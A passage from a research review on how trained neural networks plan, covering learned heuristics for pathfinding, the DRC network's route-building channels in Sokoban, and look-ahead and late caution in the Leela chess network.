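DeepCubeA, which Agostinelli and others introduced in 2019 for Rubik's Cube and similar puzzles, learns from even less. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026) describes its open-source successor, which does the same. The user supplies a program that generates problems, carries out actions and recognises goals, and DeepXube doesn't need a list of preconditions or effects. In one of its standard methods, the training target for a goal state is 0. For any other state, the package adds each action's cost to the estimate that an older copy of the network gives for the next state, and uses the lowest sum as the target.

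At first, that older copy returns 0 for everything. If every action costs 1 and the network learns its targets exactly, it first gives 1 to every non-goal state. After the next update it gives 1 to states one step from a goal and 2 to everything farther away, and each further update extends the correct distances by one step. This is also like Bellman–Ford, but the rounds take place during training and apply to whole states, whereas h-add spreads costs between facts each time it evaluates a state. A network trained this way could give good distances without computing in rounds when it is used.

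When a planner must guarantee optimal solutions, researchers can still use classical methods to compute the distances. In *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning*, Barral, Cappart and colleagues (2026) trained a network to divide each action's cost among a set of pattern databases. The network's last layer forces each action's shares to add up to 1, so the total estimate is admissible even if the network divides the costs badly. On 348 tasks, the best version solved 137, compared with 157 for computing the best division afresh in every state and 285 for saturated cost partitioning, a fast classical method. Predicting the shares took about 3% of the evaluation time, and most of the rest was spent preparing the network's input and computing the abstractions' values.

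### Would such estimates appear without help?

Researchers steered most of these networks towards goal distances. STRIPS-HGN received the relaxed task as its input, the network in *MINAR* had a design that leads to Bellman–Ford, and the cellular networks, GSP and DeepXube all learned from distances. These results leave open whether a network like the DRC would develop anything similar from a picture of the board and rewards.

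The difference is smaller than it looks, because the penalty for each step means that the DRC's value head also has to predict something close to a distance on the levels it solves. The DRC's convolutions are also suited to computing such a distance in rounds.

But none of this training specifically rewards a relaxed estimate. The targets were h*, the network's own estimate of it, or the rewards from its own play, so a network that computed h+ would be penalised wherever h+ differs from h*. It would learn a relaxed estimate only if an exact one were too hard to compute, and even then it might instead learn a method that takes less computation and works in one domain, such as counting goals or facts. The 2017 heuristics and the lifted graph networks both seem to use such methods.

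STRIPS-HGN would be a good network for testing this view, because its decoder can produce an estimate after each of the ten updates. An experimenter could compare these estimates with the values from the first ten rounds of h-add on tasks where h-add, h+ and h* differ.

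## The view that networks build a plan directly: Sokoban

A network might solve Sokoban by constructing a route for each box, checking it against the walls, and following it, without estimating distances. Most of the evidence for this view comes from the DRC, the recurrent network that Guez and colleagues designed.

### The DRC network and its early results

Researchers have mostly studied the DRC(3,3), which has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. The network receives the board as a small image. An encoder with two convolutional layers processes the image and passes the result to each of the three main layers.

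Each main layer has 32 channels, and a channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. To update a channel, the network computes each square's new number from the 3×3 block of squares around it, using the same weights, called a kernel, everywhere on the board. Apart from some board-wide averages and maxima, information therefore moves only one square per update. The last layer feeds back into the first at the next tick, so the network makes nine updates in a row for each move. It keeps its channels for the next move. A small fully connected network at the end produces the policy and the value.

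Guez and colleagues trained the DRC(3,3) for a billion steps, and it then solved 99% of new levels of the kind it had trained on. A large convolutional network without recurrence solved 96%, and a network whose structure imitates a planning algorithm solved 56%. The DRC(3,3) had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its solve rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. The solve rate of a DRC with one layer and one tick fell by 18.5%.

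A network with many good rules of thumb might also do well on these tests, but there is less reason to expect it to improve when given more time and no new information. Guez and colleagues made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. This raised the solve rate by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker DRC had failed to solve in ten attempts. A recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve.

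### Pacing before the first push

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3), with 1.29 million parameters, and studied how it uses extra time. They gave it six "thinking steps", during which the network sees the same board again and its moves have no effect. This raised the solve rate on medium levels by 4.7%, with larger gains on levels with longer solutions. On levels it solved only with the extra time, the network had otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. In one example, without thinking steps, it moved the wrong box first and then blocked a second box from its target. With six thinking steps, it placed the boxes in an order that left room for all of them.

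The agent also makes time for itself. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box and returns to where it started, although every step costs 0.1 in reward. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024) compares this to "buying time". The circles come early: Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, give step 4 as the median starting point. Several experiments in the 2024 study suggest that most of the pacing is useful to the network:

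- Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When the researchers replaced each circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 more steps in at least 60% of levels.
- They also trained versions of the network that could stand still at a lower cost than moving. The cheaper it was to stand still, the more often the agent did so instead of walking in circles. The total number of steps spent on either stayed about the same.

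The network's plan also tends to be poor when a circle begins. The researchers used a probe to read the planned box pushes and compared them with the pushes the agent later made. They scored the match with F1, which is high only if the probe finds most of the pushes and gives few false alarms. On hard levels, the score was 51% at the start of a circle and 68% at similar times when the agent was not circling. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during circles and 0.60 points otherwise.

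The network could do all this without representing that it is stalling. A probe for whether the agent was moving in a circle had an F1 score of only 31%. Training may have favoured harmless moves whenever the plan was incomplete.

Extra thinking time doesn't seem to help the network in the way it helps a standard search program. Taufeeque and colleagues found at most a weak relationship between the number of thinking steps the network needed for a level and the number of states A* expanded to solve it. Their A* used the sum of each box's distance to its nearest target, ignoring walls, as its heuristic, so a search with a better heuristic might match the network more closely.

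### Reading the plan from the activations

Better play with more time doesn't reveal what the network computes. Bush and colleagues looked for the plan itself in another DRC(3,3), which they had trained on a symbolic version of the 8×8 playing area. They expected the network to store a plan in small pieces, one for each square, and defined two concepts:

- Agent approach direction is the side from which the agent will next step onto the square.
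- Box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each concept has one of five values, either one of the four directions or "never". The correct value depends on what the agent does in the rest of the level, so the probes had to predict the network's behaviour rather than the best solution.

Single-square probes did far better on the activations than on the raw board. Giving the probes the surrounding 3×3 block helped a lot on the raw board but barely helped on the activations. The network therefore seems to store each piece of the plan at the square it concerns.

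When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions for all squares as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap. Over the first few ticks and moves, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some levels the network first formed a blocked direct route, then replaced it with a longer one. In others it changed which box should go to which target. Bush and colleagues compare the growth from both ends to bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at the same time, but these were selected examples.

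To measure how the plan changes with time, they also held the agent still for five steps in 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The probes' F1 scores rose over these ticks for both concepts, so the plan came closer to what the agent later did. Extra time also raises the solve rate, which suggests that the plan improves. The F1 scores alone can't show this, because they could also rise if the network settled on a bad plan.

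The plan and the benefit from extra thinking time appear together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million. The copies whose plans were easier to read also gained more from five extra thinking steps. This is weaker evidence than the other results, because almost any of the network's abilities would improve over the same period.

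### Changing the plan

To find out whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In "Agent-Shortcut" levels, the agent has two ways to reach the area with the boxes. In "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes are next to targets and the fourth can take either of two routes. They built 25 levels of each type, which they rotated and reflected to get 200.

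Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that leads along it. They counted the intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size.

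| Layer edited | Agent-Shortcut | Random vectors | Box-Shortcut | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors sometimes worked too, especially for the agent's path, though their success varied widely from one set to another. The difference between random vectors and the ones used in the edits was clearest for boxes in the last layer. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the edit also changed the plan on squares they had not edited, and the network filled in the rest of the long route. We would expect this if the network builds a route from connected pieces.

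In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues objected that most of these levels need little long-term planning. They tested the network on difficult standard levels, editing its activations to change the planned direction of a box at one square. The next push from that square followed the edit in 49.3% of cases. Many failures occurred where the edit would have pushed the box into an obvious dead end. The success rate was 82.5% when they counted a case as successful if any of the three other directions worked. In most cases the network went back to a better plan once they stopped editing. They suggest that the unedited activations at the other squares still contradicted the edit.

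### Channels that hold the routes

Probes combine many channels, which makes it hard to see how the network produces the plan. In a second study, first released in 2025 and later published at the ICLR conference, Taufeeque and colleagues found that many individual channels could be read without a probe. If a "box right" channel has a high value at some square, the network is planning to push a box right from there. They inspected all 96 channels of the network from 2024 and sorted them by hand:

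| Group | Channels | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Planned pushes in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Planned steps in one direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | Planned moves in several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly the targets |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The 59 channels in the first three groups are the path channels. Some hold moves up to about ten steps ahead and others hold later moves, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times.

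To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's values from only the present positions of the agent, boxes, targets and floor squares. For every channel, the predictions had a correlation of less than 0.2 with the actual values. Adding the agent's and boxes' future moves raised the average correlation to 0.66 for box-movement channels and 0.51 for agent-movement channels, so these channels contain much more than a description of the current board.

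In the erasure experiment described earlier, the path channels mattered far more to the solve rate than the other 37. The researchers also edited channels at 10,000 points in play to make the agent take a different action:

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, two types | 98.9% and 99.7% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
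| Box plan, using the earlier probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent plan, using the earlier probe | 20.7% |

The next-action channels come just before the output, so their high scores are unsurprising and provide little evidence of planning. For boxes, the channels did only slightly better than the probe, and the margins of error overlap. The improvement is much larger for the agent's own path. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and that they didn't exclude the cases where it is.

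The network turns the box plan into moves in stages. The agent-movement channels copy each box route, shifted one square to where the agent must stand to push. They also extend a path from the agent to the box. The first set of next-action channels picks out the planned direction at the agent's current square. A second set copies that direction to every square of the board, and the final layers convert it into an action.

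### How the network builds and revises a route

Because the plan is visible in individual channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could study the kernels that connect those channels. The update rule for each main layer is

- c = f · c′ + i · j
- h = o · tanh(c)

where h holds the values of the channels and c′ is the previous value of the internal memory c. The network computes each of i, j, f and o from the encoded board, the layer below, and the layer's own previous h. When the researchers replaced the memory carried over from the last move with its average, the solve rate fell by 21%. Doing the same to f lowered it by 3%. But when they did it to i, j, o or h, the network solved nothing. The plan thus passes from tick to tick mainly through the kernels that act on h.

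To see how a route begins, the researchers merged the encoder and the weights after it into single kernels of 9×9 squares. For the "box right" channel, these kernels activate squares to the right of a box, where a push to the right would take it, and squares to the left of a target, from which a push to the right would move a box onto the target. A route can therefore start at both ends before the network has found a connection between them.

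Other kernels then extend these short pieces. In the "box right" channel, a forward kernel activates the square to the right of an active square, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel activates the square to the left, from which a box could have come. Turn kernels bend the route by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's, for example from "box down" to "box right". The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route usually continues straight until something stops it.

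A single update can add only one square to a route, but the network has several channels for each direction, spread over its layers, so a route can grow by more than one square per move. On one 20×20 level, the routes extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four moves.

By themselves, the extension kernels would extend a route through a wall or past its target. The encoder and the channels that mark targets prevent this by adding negative values at those places, which cancel the extension. Together, the two kinds of kernel encode where a push moves a box and which pushes are impossible, which is part of a model of the game. The network learned this partial model without being trained to predict the next board.

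Sometimes two routes are equally good, as in one test level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the channels on the first move, with almost equal values at the box's square. The kernels between channels for different directions are mostly negative, so high values for "down" and "right" at the same square reduce each other. "Down" reinforces itself slightly more strongly than "right" does, and within the next move it had suppressed "right". When the researchers removed the kernels that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active. They call this mechanism winner-takes-all. It operates among the short-term channels, so a long-term channel can hold a later push without the push being suppressed.

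This result changes the 2024 study's low-confidence conclusion that the network doesn't search. That study had found no evidence that the network holds several plans at once or can choose between them. The later study describes both competing routes and a way to choose between them, although the network chooses square by square rather than between complete plans that each have a score. This doesn't settle whether the values in the path channels measure distance.

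The network can also abandon a partly built route. Taufeeque and colleagues observed this in a 20×20 level, where a route was growing backward from the target. At a junction, the route could go straight or turn, and it went straight because the weights for going straight are larger. It then bent at one wall and ran into another, which produced a strong negative value at the route's free end. Because the route was built backward, its free end comes first in the order of pushes, so the forward kernels carried the negative value along the route towards the target. The values along the failed route fell until the other branch at the junction could replace it. By the ninth move, the network had connected the box and the target through that branch.

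When the researchers changed the negative values near the wall to positive ones, the network kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated this test on 512 levels. Wherever the value of a planned push fell by more than half in one step after a neighbouring square's value had turned negative, they made the neighbour's value positive. This prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to negative values in short-term channels also taking part in winner-takes-all selection and in avoiding dead ends.

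The test may overstate the effect somewhat. A positive value removes the negative signal, but the kernels can also extend the positive value into the neighbouring square and support the route. Setting the value to zero would separate the two effects. Still, the network's plan to push through a wall is hard to explain unless the negative values normally block that route.

After the agent pushes a box, the encoder registers the new positions and cancels that part of the plan. The rest of the route remains in the channels, so the network doesn't have to rebuild it for every move.

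### Strengthening the kernels for larger boards

If the kernels build routes in this way, adjusting them should have predictable effects. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on boards larger than any in training. The main layers can run on a board of any size, but the final layers accept only 10×10 boards, so the researchers replaced the final layers with a 135-parameter substitute that the 2024 study had trained to read the next move. The substitute agreed with the original layers on 77.9% of moves.

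With this replacement, the network solved some levels three to four times the area of the training levels. But on zigzag levels, where a box must travel through a series of long lanes, it solved boards of up to 15×15 squares and none larger, no matter how many thinking steps it got. In another large level, the values in the path channels faded as the route grew, and a route couldn't extend more than 10 to 15 squares.

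They multiplied the weights that update and maintain the channels by 1.2. The network could then solve zigzag boards of up to 25×25. It also solved a 40×40 version of the level with the dead-end branch, which it had previously managed at 20×20 but not at 30×30. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40×40 board got stuck in a loop and the values elsewhere changed chaotically. (The main text of the paper gives 1.4 as the successful factor, but the detailed results give 1.2.)

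This result supports the claim that routes grow through repeated use of the same kernels, and that weak activation limits the length of a route. The change affected all the kernels acting on the layers' channels, so it doesn't show that the extension kernels in particular were responsible. Strengthening only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, which suggests that other parts of the network also help to maintain a route.

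### Other networks and later work

The detailed account comes from one trained network, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more from different random starting points. They automatically labelled a channel as a planning channel if its values almost perfectly separated squares with a given future move from those without it. This gave 28 to 36 planning channels per network, compared with 38 in the original. All four had similar extension kernels, and most also had the winner-takes-all pattern. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with the manual ones (an F1 score of 73.7%), and they didn't repeat the full manual analysis on the new networks.

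In the original network, the winner-takes-all pattern formed between 10 and 19 million training steps, within the first 1% of training. The weights kept growing afterwards, but the pattern stayed the same.

A network can represent a plan without recurrence. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also probed a convolutional network that keeps no state between moves, and the probe predicted its future box pushes with an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the DRC's score. But this network recomputes its whole plan at every move, so the plan doesn't improve over the first few moves as the DRC's does. No one has yet traced extension or pruning kernels in it.

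Work from 2026 mostly extends the account. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, 2026) trained Sokoban agents with recurrent convolutional layers that run only once per move. They applied Bush and colleagues' probes to a two-layer agent and a four-layer agent. The four-layer agent had the more complete plan at first, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few moves and played almost equally well. This fits the idea that such networks build a plan gradually over several moves.

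The same study trained agents that kept no information between moves. Under the smallest computing budget, the best of these needed eight layers, whereas the best recurrent agent needed four and earned more reward. A network that can continue an unfinished plan apparently has less to compute before each move.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) checked the original paper's findings by giving a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asking whether it forms internal plans. The agents had no internet access and were not shown the original paper. Chung also worked on that paper, with Bush. The agents recovered an average of 75.8% of the paper's findings, mainly those from probes. They did less well on causal interventions and did not discover that the network plans from both ends.

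The agreement isn't fully independent, because the original paper may have been in the training data of the language models behind the agents. But memory alone can't explain the result, because other AI research systems given the same task recovered at most 19.2%. The agents' failure to find bidirectional planning is weak evidence against it, because they had trouble with most findings that went beyond probing, and Taufeeque and colleagues found forward and backward kernels in the weights of five networks.

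The account is still incomplete. The 21 unlabelled channels seem to matter little for play, but nobody knows what they do. Many of the clearest demonstrations use levels built to isolate one mechanism, and the kernel analysis covers only the DRC on Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues also list behaviour that their account doesn't explain. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another, and then returns to the first to save steps, and they don't know what determines when it switches. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape can also change the agent's route, even when this doesn't affect which route is better.

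## The view that networks combine short look-ahead with rules of thumb: chess

The DRC network plans whole routes across a Sokoban board. A chess network might instead represent only the next few moves of one or two promising lines and otherwise rely on rules of thumb, such as keeping its king safe. Most of the evidence comes from Leela playing without its search program.

### Why planning heuristics do not carry over to chess

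One fixed sequence of actions is enough to solve a Sokoban level. In chess, the opponent chooses every second move, so a player needs an answer to each possible reply, and a heuristic has no fixed sequence whose cost it could estimate. Chess programs instead estimate the outcome, usually as the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

Simplifying the game doesn't give a bound either. In classical planning, delete relaxation and abstraction never overestimate the distance to the goal because they only add options for the planner. In chess, the same simplifications would also add options for the opponent, so a position could look better or worse than it is.

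The nearest relative of a pattern database is the endgame tablebase, which stores the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces. A program builds it backward from checkmate:

1. It marks every position where the player to move is checkmated as lost in 0 moves.
2. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Its distance is one more than the smallest distance among those positions.
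3. A position is lost if the player has legal moves and all of them lead to positions that are won for the opponent. Its distance is one more than the largest distance among them, because the losing side holds out as long as possible.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. All remaining positions are draws.

A pattern database needs only the minimum in step 2. Each of its entries gives a bound for many states, while a tablebase entry applies to one position. The Syzygy tables, which many chess engines use, cover positions with up to seven pieces but give no bound for a position with twenty. If a program ignored thirteen of the pieces and looked up the rest, one of the ignored pieces might prevent the stored checkmate or deliver a faster one.

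### How Leela processes a board

The version of Leela in most of these studies is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It has 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. A language model processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments. Leela's tokens are the 64 squares of the board, and each layer updates a list of 768 numbers for every square.

Each layer has two parts. In the first, 24 attention heads move information between squares. For each pair of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much the first square takes in from the second, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per head. In the second, a small feed-forward network processes each square separately. The DRC passes information mostly between neighboring squares, while an attention head can connect opposite corners of the board in a single layer. But Leela has no recurrence,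 so it must choose a move within 15 layers and can't do more computation for a hard position.

The input describes the pieces and, for each square, which other squares some piece could reach from it in one move. The policy head scores a move using only the final numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. The value head combines the numbers for all 64 squares into probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. A third output, the moves-left head, predicts how many moves remain in the game. This is the closest thing in Leela to a distance estimate, but it measures the distance to the end of the game, whoever wins, rather than to a goal. Leela's search program can use it to prefer shorter wins.

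### Evidence that Leela represents its next move

Jenner and colleagues expected to find look-ahead mainly in positions where simple rules of thumb fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They kept those that Leela solved but a network with only 390,000 parameters did not, and required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. This left 22,500 puzzles.

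In these studies, a "move" is one player's turn. The first move is the one Leela has to choose, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is Leela's next move. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, it should represent something about h4 while choosing the knight move.

The patching experiment described earlier supports this, since patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. Jenner and colleagues also patched 61 other squares one at a time, and the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. In early layers, the important square was the one where the two boards differed. In the middle layers it was the third move's landing square, and in late layers it was the first move's.

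One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 of layer 12), seems to carry much of this information. It often moves information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting the single attention weight that links these two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability from 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

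Other heads follow the way pieces move. By inspecting examples, the researchers found that, of 360 heads, 22 have weights that match knight moves, 27 match bishop moves and 29 match rook moves. They suspected that Leela uses these heads to work out what a piece could do after a future move. To test this, they took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked the information leaving its landing square. They left the connection to the square the piece comes from intact, so Leela could still represent the third move. In 60% of puzzles with longer solutions, this lowered the log odds of the first move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect.

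Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from Leela's activations, given where the first move lands. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. The high score depends partly on how the puzzles were selected, because the third move is hard to predict if Leela gets the first one wrong or the opponent has several good replies.

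The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, compared with 47% before filtering. In the remaining 17%, most effects were weaker, and the special weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined.

### Different puzzles, longer lines and alternatives

To examine this dependence, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) grouped puzzles by which moves landed on the same square. Head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's landing square and the third move went elsewhere. When all three moves landed on the same square, two heads in layer 11 mattered more. No single head stood out when all three landing squares differed, or when only the second and third moves shared one.

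Head L12H12 was more important in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, was more important in lines that don't. Leela therefore seems to have several mechanisms for different kinds of positions rather than one general procedure for looking ahead.

These mechanisms also extend beyond the third move. In five-move puzzles, the landing square of the fifth move affected the choice of the first. The effect was strongest when the opponent's second reply captured on the third move's landing square, the same kind of capture that activates L12H12 earlier in a line. In some of these puzzles, L12H12 moved information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's. A few groups of puzzles didn't fit the pattern.

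The evidence for look-ahead was weak by the seventh move. Cruz tested 2,200 seven-move puzzles and found that patching the seventh move's square had small effects. In one group of puzzles, a probe for that square did only slightly better than a probe on an untrained network.

Cruz also looked for alternative lines in 609 puzzles where Leela did not clearly favor either of two first moves, each followed by a fairly forced continuation. Corrupting the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. The effects were smaller than in the earlier experiments, and the groups shown contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

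This is evidence that Leela represents two lines at once. It's weaker evidence that Leela compares them, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1. Anything that lowers one move's probability therefore raises the others, even if the network worked out each line separately.

### The missing replies

Jenner and colleagues found no unusual effect from patching the landing square of the second move, which is the opponent's reply, even in puzzles where that square differs from the first move's. Cruz found the same for the second and fourth moves. These results are unexpected if the network runs a standard chess search, which considers the opponent's best reply to each candidate move.

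Jenner and colleagues suggest two explanations. The reply may be so obvious in these puzzles that Leela needs little computation to find it, which is plausible because they had selected for obvious replies. The other explanation is that if Leela no longer takes account of Black's strongest defence, White's attack should look at least as good as before, so patching would not lower the first move's probability.

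Cruz's probes did predict the opponent's moves with high accuracy in a group of five-move puzzles where every move lands on a different square, though they were less accurate on the fourth move than on Leela's own fifth move. Cruz concludes that Leela may represent the opponent's replies in a less direct form, which patching one square at a time can miss.

### Puzzles that Leela solves midway and then loses

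If Leela combines look-ahead with rules of thumb, the two should sometimes conflict. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of positions where this seems to happen, in a study first posted in August 2025 and since revised.

They read a complete set of move preferences from every layer. For layer 8, for example, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling steps that the policy head depends on, and passed the result to that head. This is similar to asking which move the network would play if it stopped after layer 8.

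The intermediate preferences make sense as chess. In one puzzle, the solution is a knight sacrifice followed by checkmate with a rook. Before the first layer the readout favoured queen moves, and early layers favoured captures. The knight sacrifice ranked first at layer 6, but by layer 9 the top choice was a check that loses the queen, and at layer 12 it was a rook move. The final layer gave the knight sacrifice a probability of 87.5%.

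Playing strength grew unevenly from layer to layer. In a tournament between the layers, the Elo rating (the usual measure of chess strength) rose from 351 at the input to 993 at layer 5, but reached only 1,082 at layer 10. It then rose to 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 at layer 14, the last layer. For most of the network, each layer's ranking of moves had almost no correlation with the final ranking.

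In 8,648 puzzles, some intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". To make sure Leela could follow the winning line, they included a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. Of these puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. About a fifth are checkmates in two turns, which need only one step of look-ahead.

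The look-ahead signals were still there. Patching showed the same pattern across layers as in solved puzzles, though with smaller effects, and probes identified the third move's square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The researchers then ran a stricter test on 2,068 forgotten puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the correct move was still first at layer 13. Cutting the single weight in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other weights. When they cut both the single weight and the matching weight in a layer 13 head, the figure rose to 44.4%.

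In most of these puzzles, then, the network still found the solution after the cut. Sandmann and colleagues point out that the information may travel by other routes, so the figures are lower limits. It's also possible that many of the intermediate solutions came from rules of thumb that happened to favour the right move.

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, then lost that rank in the final feed-forward step.

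The value head favoured the correct move even though the policy head did not. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gave a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move Leela chose. But this comparison gives the network a new board on which the move has already been played. On the original board, the value head predicted a win with a probability of only 21.6%:

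| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 8,648 | 23,601 |
| Median probability of the correct move, layer 13 | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Median probability of the correct move, final output | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Predicted chance of a win, original board | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Predicted chance of a win, after the correct move | 75.6% | 88.6% |
| Share of visits to the correct move in Leela's training search | 93.1% | 95.3% |

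On the original board, neither the value head nor the policy head reflects the win that the look-ahead signals indicate.

The last row gives evidence against another explanation, that Leela's training rewarded the wrong move in such positions. The researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on every forgotten puzzle, and its top choice was the correct move in 99.4% of them. These positions probably never appeared in training. The network seems to have learned a preference that works in ordinary games but fails in these positions.

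### Steering against caution

To identify this preference, Sandmann and colleagues used the formulas that Stockfish 8, an older version of a conventional chess engine, uses to score features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much its favoured moves would improve each score on average. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and later layers put more weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

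They then changed the activations at all 64 squares in a direction that made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. They calculated this direction from ordinary games, not puzzles. On 10,000 general puzzles, with the best setting, at layer 13, Leela solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. The success rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, much more than with random directions. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

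This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but with steering the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward sacrifices and attacks, so any push towards aggressive moves should help with some of them.

Another experiment supports the narrower explanation. When the researchers steered the network towards attack at layer 2, its middle layers changed little on the recovered puzzles, and about three quarters of the improvement appeared in the final layer. This suggests that steering works mainly by weakening the network's late switch to a different move.

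The final layer does more good than harm overall. When the researchers took the policy from layer 13 instead, it got 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles right, but only 76.7% of those Leela normally solves. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, found a similar trade-off when they trained a newer Leela network further. Training on puzzles alone gave their largest gains in tactics but lowered the network's rating in ordinary play by about 260 Elo points. They also found that when the original network failed a puzzle, it ranked the correct move second 71% of the time, which fits the idea that something late in the network demotes that move.

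### Separate pathways for candidate moves

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network, BT4, in finer detail. They trained substitutes for its attention and feed-forward parts that approximate the same computation using only a few active features at a time. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "the opponent's rook covers this square".

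In their main example, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, which a bishop on d3 protects. The network gave this move only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture at 35.8%. The researchers changed individual features to find out why:

- They copied the feature for "the opponent's rook covers this square" onto h7, where it did not belong. The probability of checkmate fell to 9.3%.
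- They strongly suppressed three features that carry the bishop's control from d3 to h7. It fell to 0.7%.
- They removed the feature that registers White's own pawn on g2. It rose to 90.6%.

Lin and colleagues trace the hesitation to the network putting too much weight on defence, which they link to the g2 pawn. This is only one position, but the result fits what Sandmann and colleagues found in thousands. The first intervention also suggests how Leela might represent the opponent's replies. If the network has already marked h7 as defended, it may not need to store "Black's rook captures on h7" as a separate future move.

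Lin and colleagues then compared the features behind the network's two most probable moves in many positions. For each move they took the 100 features that most affected its probability, and they measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 7.05%, compared with 0.17% for randomly chosen features. It was 1.63% in positions where the network gave one move a much higher probability and 8.39% where the two probabilities were close. Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other move.

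They describe this as parallel reasoning about different moves. The policy head would encourage some separation anyway, because it scores each move from only two squares, and two moves often involve different squares. Together with Cruz's results, the finding suggests Leela builds up support for several moves side by side. In the Sokoban network, competing routes suppress each other directly, but no one has found a comparable mechanism in Leela.

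### Skill and depth

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) used playing strength to study look-ahead in Maia-3, a separate network that imitates human players and takes a rating as part of its input. Changing the rating makes the network play like a weaker or stronger person without changing its weights. If stronger play came from looking further ahead, a higher rating might make the network rely more on its later layers, especially for moves that need a long calculation.

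Maia-3 has eight layers with 16 attention heads each. Litman removed each head in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2,500, and measured how much the score of a given move changed. The average layer number, weighted by these changes, shows how deep in the network the important heads are.

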